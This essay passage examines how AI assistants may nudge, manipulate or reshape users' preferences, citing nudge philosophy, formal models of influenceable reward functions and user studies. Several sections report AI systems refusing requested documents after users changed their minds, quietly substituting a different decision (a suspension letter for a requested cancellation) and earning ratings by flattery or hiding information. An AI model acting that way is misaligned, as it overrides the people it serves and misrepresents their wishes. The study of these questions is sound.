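This is awkward for assistants, because the people who most want one are often busy, tired or distracted. The same draft could be a nudge on a quiet Sunday and a prod on a Wednesday evening when Ana has already approved thirty other things. Saghai would judge a public health campaign by its effect on an average member of the group it targets, since little else is practical for a campaign. Brynn Welch disagreed in a reply, *Shifting the concept of nudge* (2013), which argued that we have to ask whether the influence is easy to resist from the perspective of the person it affects. Welch's standard suits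 a personal assistant better, because the assistant deals with one person and may have good evidence of how tired she is.

Deception fails Saghai's test as well. In one experiment he discusses, researchers led people to believe they had loved asparagus as children, and the participants later wanted to eat more of it. An assistant that wrongly told Ana "you loved this restaurant last spring" would do something similar, even if the mistake was honest. She would have little reason to doubt it, because one purpose of an assistant is to remember such things for her.

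Ana's assistant reads the message before she does, so its suggestion may reach her before she has any wish about Thursday. Saghai says his test doesn't apply when an influence creates a preference from nothing, because a person who doesn't yet want to refuse has no basis for resisting it. Such an influence isn't a nudge, though it isn't necessarily wrong. He limits this exception to cases where the person couldn't have worked out an answer from what she already cared about. Ana probably could, because she has views about her friend and her choir, but she would have much less to go on if the assistant suggested taking up pottery.

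A nudge can be both effective and easy to resist if most of the people it moves don't mind either way. If an assistant drafts an acceptance to an invitation, the draft might sway many undecided users and have no effect on those who wanted to stay at home. So we can learn little about autonomy from a high acceptance rate until we know which users accepted.

Saghai thinks some choices need more protection than others. Choices such as those about having children or dying shape a life so deeply that even an easily resisted nudge may be too much. Many everyday choices matter so little to running one's own life that a stronger push would be acceptable. By this standard, an assistant may steer Ana between two restaurants fairly freely. It should be more careful about influencing whether she goes, and more careful still if her next absence would lose her a place in the choir.

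### Do nudges exploit flaws or give reasons?

Some people would object even to a nudge that passed Saghai's test. Collins (2018), in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, remarks that many people feel uneasy about nudges but struggle to say what is wrong with them. He finds the best explanation in a 2010 essay by Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch. They accept that nudges leave people's options open, but argue that people can still lose control over how they evaluate those options. They call attempts to undermine that control "as threatening to liberty, broadly understood, as is overt coercion" (quoted in Gingerich 2015). On this view, the drafted acceptance is objectionable because it relies on Ana's laziness. If she accepts because typing a refusal is tedious, her reason for going has nothing to do with her friend or the choir.

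Hausman (2022) later raised a doubt about the goal of nudging in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, which notes that nudges use the same mental mechanisms that cause the mistakes they are supposed to correct. To call a choice a mistake, a nudger needs a standard, and Thaler and Sunstein use the preferences the person would have without her errors and biases. But behavioural economists have found that people lack a stable ranking of their options, so there may be no such preferences. If Ana's answer changes within the hour, the assistant can't call either answer the corrected one without taking a side.

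In *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* (2019), the philosopher Neil Levy argues that nudges do not bypass reasoning. On his view, a default works as an implicit recommendation. People reasonably suppose that whoever set it thought it a good option for most of them, so following it is reasonable in the same way as following spoken advice. People rely on defaults more when tired or busy, which critics take as a sign that defaults exploit laziness. Levy replies that it makes sense to rely on advice more when you are temporarily worse at judging for yourself.

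Levy applies this to an experiment with lung specialists. Researchers described a patient to one group and asked whether to order a scan, and 54% ordered one. They told another group that a scan had already been ordered but not yet done, and 71% let it go ahead. The researchers concluded that the doctors were biased towards leaving things as they were. Levy thinks the doctors were sensibly treating a colleague's decision as evidence.

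Both explanations fit the figures. Researchers could separate them by telling another group of doctors that a computer error had put the scan on the list. If most of them still let the scan go ahead, they would be showing inertia rather than respect for a colleague.

How well Levy's argument works for Ana depends on the same question. A drafted acceptance gives her a reason to go only if the draft depends in some way on whether going is a good idea. If the assistant drafted it because she usually says yes, it only reflects habits she already knows about. If the assistant drafted it because users tap "approve" more often when they see an acceptance, she learns nothing about Thursday from it. Levy agrees that bad defaults can undermine autonomy, because he thinks they give people bad reasons, much as lies do. So his argument excuses only the suggestions that are based on an honest judgement,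 and Ana usually can't see what a suggestion is based on.

### How strong are ordinary nudges?

How much these questions matter depends partly on how well nudges work. In 2022 Stephanie Mertens and colleagues combined more than 200 studies and found an average effect of *d* = 0.43, where *d* is the difference between the averages of the nudged and unnudged groups, divided by how much individuals vary. An effect of this size means that the average nudged person does more of what the nudge encourages than about 67% of people who weren't nudged. Changes to the structure of a choice, such as defaults, had the largest effects.

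However, journals tend to publish successes, so failed trials may be missing from the analysis. Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same data that year with a statistical correction for these missing trials, and the average effect fell to about 0.04. At that size, the average nudged person is ahead of only about 52% of people who weren't nudged, and there was no good evidence after the correction that the true average was above zero. But they also found that effects varied greatly between studies, so some nudges may work well even if the typical one hardly works.

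Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos avoided much of this problem by obtaining the records of every suitable trial that two American government "nudge units" had run. The trials covered about 23 million people. On average, the nudges raised the share of people who took the encouraged action by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attribute most of the gap to journals favouring striking results from small trials.

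It is hard to call an effect of 1.4 percentage points a threat to anyone's self-government. But most of the government trials used letters, emails and similar messages, which people receive only occasionally. Ana may approve forty things a week. If each came with a nudge that strong, the nudges would change about 29 of her decisions in a year. This is only an illustration, because nobody knows whether the figure applies to assistants. The effect could be smaller for someone who has learned to ignore suggestions, or larger if the assistant finishes the work and she only has to agree.

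### Nudges that learn

Ordinary nudges are also crude. Everyone gets the same letter, and it doesn't change when people ignore it. In 2017 the legal scholar Karen Yeung introduced the word "hypernudge" for nudges that software personalises from data and continually updates. She described three feedback loops, in which the system adjusts what a person sees in response to what they do, sends data about them back to whoever runs it, and changes its approach as it detects patterns across all its users.

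Suppose Ana tends to decline invitations when the assistant asks in the morning and accept them when it asks at ten at night. An assistant that learns from her acceptances will start asking at ten, even if nobody intends this or knows that she is more tired by then. In Saghai's terms, the assistant has turned a nudge into a prod by finding the circumstances in which Ana resists least, which a fixed letter could do only by luck.

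Personalisation also makes nudges harder to discuss in public. If everyone sees the same warning label, people who dislike it can complain about it together. Koralus argues that if each person gets different nudges, all they share may be a general notice that their assistant sometimes steers them, which would be about as useful as a website's cookie banner. In *Power to Nudge*, Schmidt responds to the related objection that governments can easily hide nudges and so escape control. He replies that governments can publish their nudges and let voters reject them. He also favours more public nudging where it would counteract hidden nudging by private companies. His reply applies to a company's assistant only if someone can make the company disclose its nudges.

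It isn't clear how much personalisation strengthens a nudge. The nearest trials with language models concern political argument rather than defaults or timing. In 2025 Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate online against another person or GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age and politics, it was more persuasive than a human in about 64% of the debates with a clear winner. Without those facts it had no reliable advantage. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, who tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain, found that personalising the arguments added less than one percentage point. Ana's assistant would have years of her messages and a record of when she says yes, and neither group gave a model that kind of information.

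### When does steering become manipulation?

It looks like manipulation to ask Ana at ten at night because she says yes at that hour, but philosophers disagree about why. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argued in 2019 that manipulation is hidden influence that exploits a weakness in how a person decides. In their view, it depends on the person not noticing the tactic, because she could take it into account if she did.

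Michael Klenk thinks that manipulation is often hidden but needn't be. The victim of a guilt trip, for example, usually knows what is happening. On his account, manipulators are all careless in the same way. They choose a method because it works, without caring whether it helps the other person see good reasons for doing what they want.

The two definitions lead to different conclusions when the company is open about its methods. If it tells Ana that the assistant asks when she is most likely to agree, the influence is no longer hidden, so Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum would have less to object to. Klenk would still object, because the timing has nothing to do with whether she ought to go. Influence can also be hidden without being manipulative on Klenk's account. If the assistant quietly moved the choir director's warning about Ana's solo to the top of her screen, Ana might not notice,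 but the assistant would have moved it so that she saw a good reason.

Klenk's account seems to fit assistants better, because disclosure is easy and people seldom read it. But software doesn't care about anything, so the carelessness has to belong to the people who trained it to win acceptances and never checked why users accepted. The account may also cover too much, because a friend who says "oh, come on, it'll be fun" isn't thinking carefully about Ana's reasons either. Lawmakers who want to ban manipulation face the same choice between a narrow definition and a broad one.

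Someone can manipulate a person even when she reasons well. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, agrees with Levy that people can reason well when nudged, since following a default is often a good rule of thumb. But designers can use this good sense to steer people where they want. If Ana sensibly trusts her assistant to list the most suitable restaurant first, a restaurant can profit from that trust by paying for the top place.

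### Sunstein's choice engines

Sunstein thinks AI can fix the main faults of nudging. *Choice engines and paternalistic AI* (Sunstein, 2024) proposes "choice engines", AI systems that help people choose when they lack information or have a bias that will harm them later. A choice engine for cars might correct for a buyer's habit of ignoring fuel costs while leaving her free to buy any car. Because people care about different things, he wants these systems to be highly personalised and to keep every option open.

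Some of the evidence for personalising nudges is good. Sunstein (2024), in *Brave New World?*, discusses home energy-use reports. Some people would pay not to receive them, so it would be better to send them only to those who want them and would benefit. Koralus mentions a similar finding that warning labels on sugary drinks had little effect on people with poor self-control, whom they were meant to help, and more effect on people who didn't need them and disliked them. In cases like these, personalised nudges would interfere with fewer people, which would benefit autonomy as well as welfare.

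In *Liberal AI*, his latest defence, Sunstein (2026) claims that choice engines can respect autonomy and dignity. He draws on Mill and the economist Friedrich Hayek, who both defended freedom of choice partly because individuals know more about their own circumstances than any official. An AI that knows a person's finances and habits weakens that argument. Sunstein responds that she should keep the right to refuse. He also accepts that companies could build choice engines that exploit people's biases, and wants legal safeguards against this.

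Cosmos Institute's essay *Brave New Nudge* makes two main objections to the proposal. The first, which Mill also raised, is that a person who always follows good advice may lose the ability to judge it. Testing this requires evidence from people who have used assistants for a long time. The second, which doesn't depend on such evidence, is that a choice engine has to decide which of a person's inclinations are biases, because it aims at what she would choose if she had enough information and no biases. Ana's readiness to drop everything for a friend might be a failure of self-control or the best thing about her. If the engine treats it as a failure and steers her towards choir, it has settled what her values are while appearing only to help her follow them.

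Sunstein's proposal withstands this objection where people agree about what counts as a mistake. Hardly anyone wants to overpay for electricity or misread an insurance policy. The proposal is also easier to defend when the person can say which inclinations she wants corrected, as when Ana asks for a warning before she misses a second rehearsal in a row. It is harder to defend when the engine applies the same method to her friendships and how she spends her evenings, about which she has given no instructions and may have no settled view.

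Koralus doubts that people would freely choose to buy an AI agent that nudges them the way a health agency does with gruesome warnings on cigarette packets. In his view, personal versions of government nudges make sense only if someone other than the user controls the AI. But some people do pay for pressure, such as gamblers who install software to block betting sites. Koralus is right that most people wouldn't, which suggests asking of any nudge whether its user would have paid for it.

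### Would nudging at scale stop people learning?

Koralus's main argument is about what happens when nearly everyone makes decisions with the help of AI. Like Hayek, he thinks societies learn by letting many people try different things and respond to the results. Prices and scientific theories improve because people who get them wrong find out and adjust, without anyone deciding centrally what bread should cost or which theory is true. He values this capacity to adjust more than any particular result it has produced, because circumstances keep changing.

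Koralus uses pensions to show that a default can be right today and still leave people less able to cope when it stops being right. For much of the twentieth century, many employers in Europe and the United States promised a pension based on salary, and workers could sensibly accept what they got without thinking about it. When employers and governments changed the rules, this habit left people unprepared. Automatic enrolment helps them now, but it also means they don't have to learn about pensions, and it typically puts their money into funds that track the whole stock market. If circumstances changed again and such funds became a poor choice, which Koralus doesn't predict, millions of people would hold them and have little practice at choosing something else.

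An AI that nudges people in every part of life would make the problem worse, because its advice always rests on some model of how the world works. People would seldom try the options the model rules out, so any mistakes in it would go unnoticed and uncorrected. Koralus adds that people partly find out what they value by making decisions, so an assistant that nudges those decisions could also narrow the standards by which people judge it.

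Suppose fifty singers each eat out once a month, and each has a 4% chance of trying an unfamiliar but excellent restaurant. If they choose independently, the chance that at least one of them discovers it in a given month is 1 − 0.96⁵⁰, or about 87%, and she can tell the others. If all fifty instead follow one assistant, which has a 4% chance of sending everybody there, the restaurant still gets an average of two visits a month, but the chance that anyone discovers it that month is only 4%.

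In this example, the singers learn less because they make the same choices, not because they were nudged. An assistant that sent different singers to different places would restore most of the 87%, and might do better than people who always go back to the same pizzeria. Recommendation software can deliberately vary its suggestions this way. Koralus would object that the public would have even less control over a central system that designs experiments on its users and revises its own values from the results. That is a good objection, but it concerns control rather than learning.

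Competition between assistants would also help, though perhaps not much. Koralus notes that models from different companies may give similar advice because they were trained on the same data.

Ana also still learns from a dinner she didn't plan, such as whether the food was good and whether she missed the singing. But she doesn't practise noticing the conflict and guessing how she will feel about it, and trial and error improves those skills only if she makes the guesses herself. Nobody has measured how much of this practice assistants remove. Koralus argues mainly from the success of science and markets, and both have succeeded despite a good deal of imitation. For example, chefs still invent dishes even though diners have followed restaurant guides for a century.

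His argument also depends on nudges being effective. If assistants influenced people as weakly as government letters do, nearly everyone would choose as before, and society would lose very little experimentation. The concern is more serious if people stop considering alternatives at all, which is possible with an assistant that is usually right. One widely used assistant would be enough to cause this, without government involvement.

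Koralus expects other people to exploit such an assistant too. Firms that once helped businesses rank higher in search results now offer to get them mentioned in ChatGPT's answers. If most of a city's diners let one assistant choose where they eat, a restaurant could do better by learning how the assistant picks restaurants than by improving its food.

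## Can a system that learns preferences also change them?

Ana's assistant predicts what she wants from what she has done, but some of what she has done was the assistant's idea. This could make its record of her preferences less accurate, even if her preferences stay the same. It could also change her preferences, so that after a year of suggested dinners she would rather go to dinner than to choir.

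It is hard to tell from outside whether Ana's preferences have changed or only the record of them has, because in both cases the record is full of dinners and Ana keeps saying yes. If only the record has changed, the assistant is wrong about her, and better record-keeping could correct the error. But if Ana has changed, the assistant is right about what she wants now, and the question is whether it should have had a part in changing her.

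### A record that confirms itself

An urn model from probability theory illustrates the first effect. In the original version, someone draws a ball from an urn and returns it with another of the same colour, which makes that colour more likely on the next draw. Here the urn represents the assistant's record. The model is deliberately crude, and no product works exactly like this.

Suppose the record starts with one choir evening and one dinner. Each week the assistant proposes a choir evening or a dinner, each with a probability equal to its share of the record. Ana accepts every proposal, and the assistant adds each one to the record.

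The first proposal is equally likely to be dinner or choir. If it is dinner, the record holds two dinners and one choir evening, so the chance of dinner the next week is 2/3. After a second dinner it is 3/4. The chance of three dinners in a row is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4, or 1/4, which is twice as high as if the assistant tossed a coin each week. After *n* weeks, every number of dinners from 0 to *n* is equally likely. The share of dinners eventually settles, but it can settle anywhere between 0 and 1. The chance that more than 90% of Ana's evenings end up the same kind is one in five.

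Chance in the first few evenings largely determines where the share of dinners settles. The first evening moves it from 50% to either 67% or 33%, but once the record holds 200 evenings, one more moves it by less than half a percentage point. Ana's real preference has no effect because the model doesn't include it. Because she has accepted every proposal, the assistant's predictions of what she wants appear perfect.

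Now suppose Ana chooses for herself a fraction *r* of the time, and on those evenings she picks dinner with probability *q*, which is her real preference. Each new evening shrinks the expected gap between the record and *q* by a factor of 1 − *r*/*N*, where *N* is the number of evenings then in the record. After 1,000 choices, the fraction of the initial gap that remains is:

(1 − *r*/3) × (1 − *r*/4) × … × (1 − *r*/1002)

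If *r* is 0.1, this comes to about 0.55. If Ana prefers choir four times out of five, the correct figure for dinner is 20%. The recorded figure starts at 50% and, on average, is still 36% after 1,000 choices, which would take nearly ten years at two choices a week. If she made half the choices herself, only about 5% of the initial gap would remain after the same number of choices.

The record improves slowly because the assistant treats every evening as equally good evidence. Ana chose about 100 of the 1,000 evenings herself. If the assistant counted only those, its estimate would typically be within about four percentage points of her real preference. Designers can fix much of this by having the assistant note on which evenings it made a suggestion, as long as Ana sometimes chooses without it. The model also leaves out the fact that real users refuse some suggestions. Refusals would correct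 the record faster, but only if people think about suggestions before approving them.

### When the person changes too

Better records don't help if Ana's own preferences have changed. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster described one way this happens. The title comes from the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster called a preference adaptive if it has shifted to fit what a person can get, without her intending or noticing the shift. Suppose Ana misses so many rehearsals that the choir director gives her solo to someone else, and she then decides that choir was never much fun. Her new opinion makes the loss easier to bear, but it isn't based on anything new she has learned about the choir.

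Elster distinguished sour grapes from deliberately training oneself to want what one can have, and from learning by experience. He thought we can usually tell sour grapes from learning when the lost option returns. If the director offers Ana another solo and she is keen again, her indifference was probably sour grapes. If she still prefers dinner after trying both kinds of evening, she has probably learned something about herself.

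Elster used adaptive preferences to question the idea that a society does well by its members if it gives them what they want, since it could also satisfy them by getting them to want less. An assistant whose makers judge it by user satisfaction could do the same. But adaptation can also be good, as when a singer who has lost her voice comes to love listening. Donald Bruckner argued in 2009 that many adaptive preferences are reasonable, and that whether one is reasonable depends on how the person herself appraises it.

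Ana's tastes might also change without her losing anything. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews experiments in which people valued an option more after choosing it, and the rejected option less. This happens most often when they had no strong preference to begin with, which is also when a drafted acceptance is most likely to sway Ana. If she is undecided and approves the dinner, she may like dinners slightly more afterwards, which would make the assistant's next prediction slightly more accurate.

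### Earlier, current or later preferences

Telling an assistant to give Ana what she wants isn't enough if the assistant can change what she wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical framework for this problem. AI researchers usually model what a person wants as a single, unchanging reward function, which scores the results of a system's actions. In this framework, the reward function depends on the person's state of mind, which the system's actions can alter. The system counts as influencing the person if her state of mind develops differently than it would have if the system had done nothing.

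One of their examples is Bob, who doesn't believe in conspiracy theories. A system can turn him into a believer by showing him conspiracy content. He scores the content at −100 the first time, but once he believes, he scores it at +100 each time. Whether the system should convert him depends on whether the content is judged by his original preferences or his new ones.

One option is for the system to satisfy the preferences Bob has at each moment. Converting him then loses 100 points at the first step and gains 100 at every later step. The system comes out ahead from the third step onwards, so it should convert him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time have roughly this goal. They also prove that, in a simplified case with two possible reward functions, a system that plans far enough ahead has an incentive to change a person if it can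 earn a higher average reward afterwards than it ever could before.

Satisfying Bob's final preferences is worse, because the converted Bob scores everything, including his own conversion. Even the initial loss disappears, so under this objective the system should convert him at once. The usual way of training chatbots is similar, because people rate answers after reading them. A chatbot can then earn a good rating by flattering the rater or hiding information, as long as the rater ends up pleased.

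Satisfying Bob's initial preferences would protect him as he is now. But if he had started out as a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep him that way, and would try to restore his beliefs if he began to doubt them. Aiming to satisfy initial preferences can even lead a system to change someone's preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate being one. A system that served his initial ambition would push him to become a poet and keep him one after he had come to hate it.

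An assistant with the first goal might make Ana easier to please. One with the second could change her tastes in any way it liked, as long as she approved in the end. One with the third might hold her to a resolution she made in January and had good reason to drop.

Making the system plan less far ahead doesn't reliably help. A system that considers only the next click has no reason to spend time converting Bob, but it will still show him misleading headlines, because it ignores how they will erode his trust later. Carroll and colleagues compare eight goals and find that each either allows objectionable influence or is too cautious to be useful. The most cautious goal lets the system act only if every version of the person, including those she might become, would consider the result at least as good as if it had done nothing. In many of their examples, this goal leaves the system unable to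 do anything. It could even rule out a rehearsal reminder if some possible future Ana would resent it.

These invented examples show that a goal can reward bad influence, but they aren't evidence that any assistant has learned to exert it. The mathematics also doesn't determine which influence is bad. If we replace the conspiracy content with piano lessons that a child hates at first and later loves, the same numbers describe good teaching. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that a different story can make the same influence seem desirable.

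### Holding people to their past

An assistant that serves an earlier version of Ana might keep her from changing, and researchers have since studied this danger more closely. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a person whose circumstances keep changing. In the simplest version, three rates matter:

- *w* is how fast her values adjust to her circumstances.
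- *α* is how strongly the assistant pulls her values towards its picture of her.
- *λ* is how fast the assistant updates that picture.

If circumstances change at a steady speed *v*, her values lag behind them by *v*/*w* without the assistant's pull and by (*v*/*w*) × (1 + *α*/*λ*) with it. The simulations' standard settings are 0.1 for both *α* and *λ*, which doubles the lag. Raising *α* to 0.4 makes the lag five times as large as it is without the pull.

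She may not notice, because the gap between her values and the assistant's estimate of them is *v*/*λ* however strong the pull. So the assistant seems as accurate as ever, and in the simulations people kept relying on it even when both had fallen far behind.

The result depends on the assumption that assistants pull people towards their past values, but Tomašev and colleagues didn't test this assumption on people. The model also assumes that some set of values best fits a person's circumstances, which is hard to apply to a choice between a friend and a choir. If everyone around Ana gave up singing and she carried on, she might count as maladapted in the model, though she could just be loyal.

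If Ana picks choir one week and dinner the next, she may only be inconsistent, so the obvious remedy of updating the assistant's picture of her faster could mislead it. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) makes a similar point about people's moral judgements. If their views have developed, it may make sense to reweight their earlier answers, but if they are answering partly at random, the system should use methods that resist noise. The assistant has to know why someone's answers changed before it can choose between these approaches.

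Even when the assistant accepts that Ana has changed her mind, it may still act on her old plan. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) tested an AI agent with simulated users who revised their requests partway through a task. The agent did worse than when users made no revisions, unless the user restated the final request at the end. The paper suggests that conclusions based on the old request can remain after the request itself is gone, and recommends removing them too. If Ana says she is going to choir after all, the assistant should delete the dinner and the apology, and cancel the taxi to the restaurant.

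Some assistants also resist when users change their minds. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) collects 118 public reports of how AI systems handled users' past conversations or current wishes. In one, a user asked for one last image, and the assistant listed the day's previous "final" attempts, called the requests procrastination and refused. Such reports can't show how common this is, so Yang ran two experiments.

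In the first, six AI models each talked for ten rounds with a simulated executive who had removed a senior employee called Alex. The executive either insisted that the removal was right, wavered about it, or gradually came to regret it. The executive then asked for a document that went against the conversation. Executives who had insisted or wavered asked for an offer to take Alex back, while those who had come to regret the removal asked for an announcement that the company would hire someone else. Yang ran each combination of model and history 15 times, for 270 runs.

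The models withheld the document in 73 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 withheld it in 41 of its 45 runs, and GPT-5.5 in none. Yang also gave five of the models the same requests without any earlier conversation, and they wrote the document all 130 times. This suggests that the models were reacting to the earlier conversation rather than to the request. When the models wrote the document after a conversation, 71 of the 197 documents contained changes nobody had asked for, such as an added apology.

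In another scenario, a founder discussed taking a company public, decided to keep it private, and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of the model's 90 responses reported the decision faithfully. In 45 the model withheld the email, and in 36 it wrote one that announced a pause or delay instead.

Withholding isn't always wrong. The executive gave no reason for the reversal, and a good human adviser might also have asked what had changed. Changing the decision inside the email is harder to defend, because a founder in a hurry might send it without noticing the change.

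Yang's second experiment tested what people do with such a letter. In it, 360 American participants imagined investing $10,000 in a start-up and worked with an assistant on a letter recommending it to others. They then learned that the lead investor had pulled out $6,000. All of them chose to withdraw and asked the assistant for a letter cancelling their investment. Yang had scripted the assistant's replies and randomly assigned participants to one of six versions.

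| What the assistant did | Sent a letter | Sent the cancellation they had asked for | Finally preferred to suspend the investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the cancellation | 88% | 88% | 43% |
| Questioned the decision, citing the participant's earlier reasons | 47% | 47% | 65% |
| Questioned it without citing those reasons | 55% | 55% | 57% |
| Asked whether the participant wanted its view | 61% | 61% | 57% |
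| Openly resisted | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Wrote a letter suspending the investment instead | 87% | 12% | 70% |

Three quarters of the people who received the substituted letter sent it. They felt no more challenged than people whose assistant had obeyed. The two groups averaged 2.57 and 2.52 on a seven-point scale of how much the assistant had questioned their decision.

Of the 45 people who sent the substituted letter, 11 said afterwards that they still wanted to cancel, so the letter didn't reflect what they wanted. The other 34 said they wanted to suspend. The letter may have changed some of their minds, but Yang asked only after they had sent it, so they may also have adjusted their answers to fit what they had done. Many had probably been half-hearted about cancelling, since 43% of those with the obedient assistant also ended up preferring to suspend.

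The participants had no real money at stake, and they could ask for changes to the letter but not edit it themselves. People might read a real letter more carefully. It made no detectable difference whether the assistant cited participants' earlier reasons when it questioned them. So this experiment shows that people often send a letter that departs from their instructions, but not that their history with the assistant made them more likely to do so. Newer models may also behave differently from the six in the first experiment.

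### Which changes are acceptable?

Friends, teachers and books change people's preferences too. Ana may have joined the choir only because a music teacher talked her into it, but few people would think this makes her love of singing less her own. Kanwal and Tran argue that AI systems can't avoid influencing preferences and that such influence isn't bad in itself. Someone who objects to an assistant's influence therefore has to explain how it differs from a teacher's.

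Unlike a book, an assistant can keep adjusting its suggestions to Ana's responses, as a hypernudge does. Friends adjust too, but Ana usually knows what they want from her. If a company trains an assistant to get its suggestions accepted, the assistant can succeed by serving Ana's tastes or by changing them so they are easier to serve. A good teacher, by contrast, wants her pupils to become able to disagree with her. But some teachers indoctrinate, some friends manipulate, and a company could train an assistant towards a better goal, so these differences don't make every assistant's influence unacceptable.

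Allowing any change that comes from learning may not be enough. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that people's values also change without becoming better informed. If Ana finds out that the restaurant is too noisy to talk in, her new preference is better informed than the old one. But if she gradually comes to care more about dinners and less about singing, she needn't have discovered any fact that makes one preference better than the other.

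Kanwal and Tran propose five limits on how a system may change someone:

- It should not set her passing wants against her deeper commitments.
- She should approve of what happened when she looks back on it.
- It should not change her much more, or much faster, than some baseline, such as life without the system or lessons from a human tutor.
- It should not make her factual beliefs less accurate.
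- When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

The second limit wouldn't protect Bob on its own, because he would look back on his conversion with approval. The fourth would protect him if the conspiracy theories were false. But Ana could drift from choir to dinners without believing anything false, and be happy about it afterwards. In her case, much depends on the third limit, and therefore on whether she would have drifted as far without the assistant. Nobody can observe what one person would have done without it, though a company could estimate the average effect by randomly withholding suggestions from some users. Kanwal and Tran leave open how much change is too much and how to measure it.

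Researchers who study real conversations need a rule they can apply to a transcript. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) counts a value as distorted only if the user connects their discomfort or regret to something the AI said or did, for example by saying they felt "talked into" a moral position. This rule avoids treating every change of mind as damage, but it misses anyone who, like Elster's fox, is content with the result or who never notices the influence.

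Historical accounts of autonomy have a similar weakness, since they rely on Ana's own judgement of how her taste changed. Without asking her, outsiders can check whether the company rewards the assistant for making her easier to please, and whether she can still go back to the choir. The assistant could also apply Elster's test by suggesting rehearsal now and then, even after months of dinners. If Ana goes and still prefers dinner, she has at least compared the two recently.

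## How do people respond to help they did not ask for?

People may never notice that an assistant has changed them if they are content with the change. To find out how often this happens, researchers have to measure both how help changes people and how people feel about it. They have seldom done both for assistants that book tables or answer invitations. Much of the evidence comes instead from writing tools, which have offered to finish people's sentences for years.

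### Autocomplete that takes sides

In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) report two experiments with 2,582 participants in total. They preregistered both by putting their plans on record beforehand, which makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis afterwards.

In the first experiment that Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised tests in education. Some wrote without help. Others used an autocomplete tool based on GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour the tests. As they typed, the tool suggested phrases of about 24 words, which they could add by pressing tab. A third group had no autocomplete but read a list of the AI's arguments before starting. Everyone then answered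 a survey that mixed the question about testing with unrelated questions to make its purpose less obvious.

People who had written with the biased tool ended up nearly half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than people who had written alone. This average difference could mean that nearly everyone moved slightly, or that almost half moved a full point and the rest did not move.

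The autocomplete also had a stronger effect than the list. If it had worked only by giving people arguments they found convincing, the list should have worked about as well. But people may have skimmed the list and paid more attention to phrases that appeared while they were writing, in which case they were still responding to arguments, though only to those on one side.

About 30% of the people with autocomplete never accepted a suggestion, yet their opinions also shifted towards the AI's view. People chose whether to accept suggestions, so those who never did may have differed from the others to begin with. But people who disagreed with the AI were presumably more likely to reject its suggestions, which makes the shift more surprising.

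In the second experiment, the researchers asked 1,097 participants for their opinions weeks before the writing task. Each participant then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The tool, now based on GPT-4, leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. People who used it moved from their earlier positions towards the tool's, while people who wrote without it didn't.

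Most participants who saw biased suggestions called the AI reasonable and balanced, and most completely disagreed that it had influenced them. The researchers told some participants about the bias before they wrote and others right after, but neither approach reduced the AI's influence on their views. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

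This finding poses a problem for the view that hidden influence is objectionable because a person who knew about it could allow for it. These participants knew in general that the tool was biased and still didn't allow for it. However, a person can know that a tool is biased without noticing that a particular suggestion is slanted. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that her team wonders whether a warning has to appear beside the suggestion to have any effect.

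Nobody knows yet why people's opinions shift. They may adjust their opinions to match what they have just written, or read their own essays as evidence of what they think. The AI's arguments may also be fresher in their minds. If that is the whole explanation, the effect could fade once they remember other arguments. The researchers measured only short-term effects, so they don't know whether the effect fades or whether months of suggestions would make it larger.

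The researchers also made their tools biased on purpose, so the experiments show that autocomplete can change people's opinions without their noticing, but not how much ordinary email autocomplete does. Bias can also arise unintentionally. An assistant that had learned to draft acceptances because users approve them more often would lean towards dinner in everything it showed Ana. She might be harder to sway about her own Thursday plans than about fracking because she knows more about them, or easier if she hadn't yet made up her mind.

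*Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes a similar, earlier experiment by Maurice Jakesch that also found this effect. More than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Those with a biased AI assistant were twice as likely as those without AI to write a paragraph supporting the view it was biased toward, and were also more likely to say afterwards that they held that view. Several of the same researchers worked on both projects, so an independent replication would still be useful.

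### How a suggestion gets into an essay

People's accounts of writing with such a tool help explain how it could influence them without their noticing. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) asked 19 people in the United States and Britain to write about social media with an assistant that was for or against it. Suggestions appeared when the writer paused for about two seconds. Immediately afterwards, each participant watched a replay of the session and explained what they had been thinking at each point.

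Most writers began by searching their own memories. One recalled that his wife had lost friends over political arguments online. When the assistant offered a suggestion, the writers stopped looking for something to say and started checking the suggestion. "Now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing," one complained. "I'm reading the sentence." Several said this was easier than coming up with their own ideas, and some took the polished prose as a sign that the AI knew the subject.

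People checked the suggestions leniently, mostly asking whether they agreed with a suggestion, or at least didn't disagree, and rarely whether it was what they had wanted to say. One participant had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media, but accepted one criticism after another because the criticisms "weren't wrong". Many statements about social media would pass that test, so the assistant could influence what the essay was about by choosing which ones to show, without getting anyone to write something they thought false.

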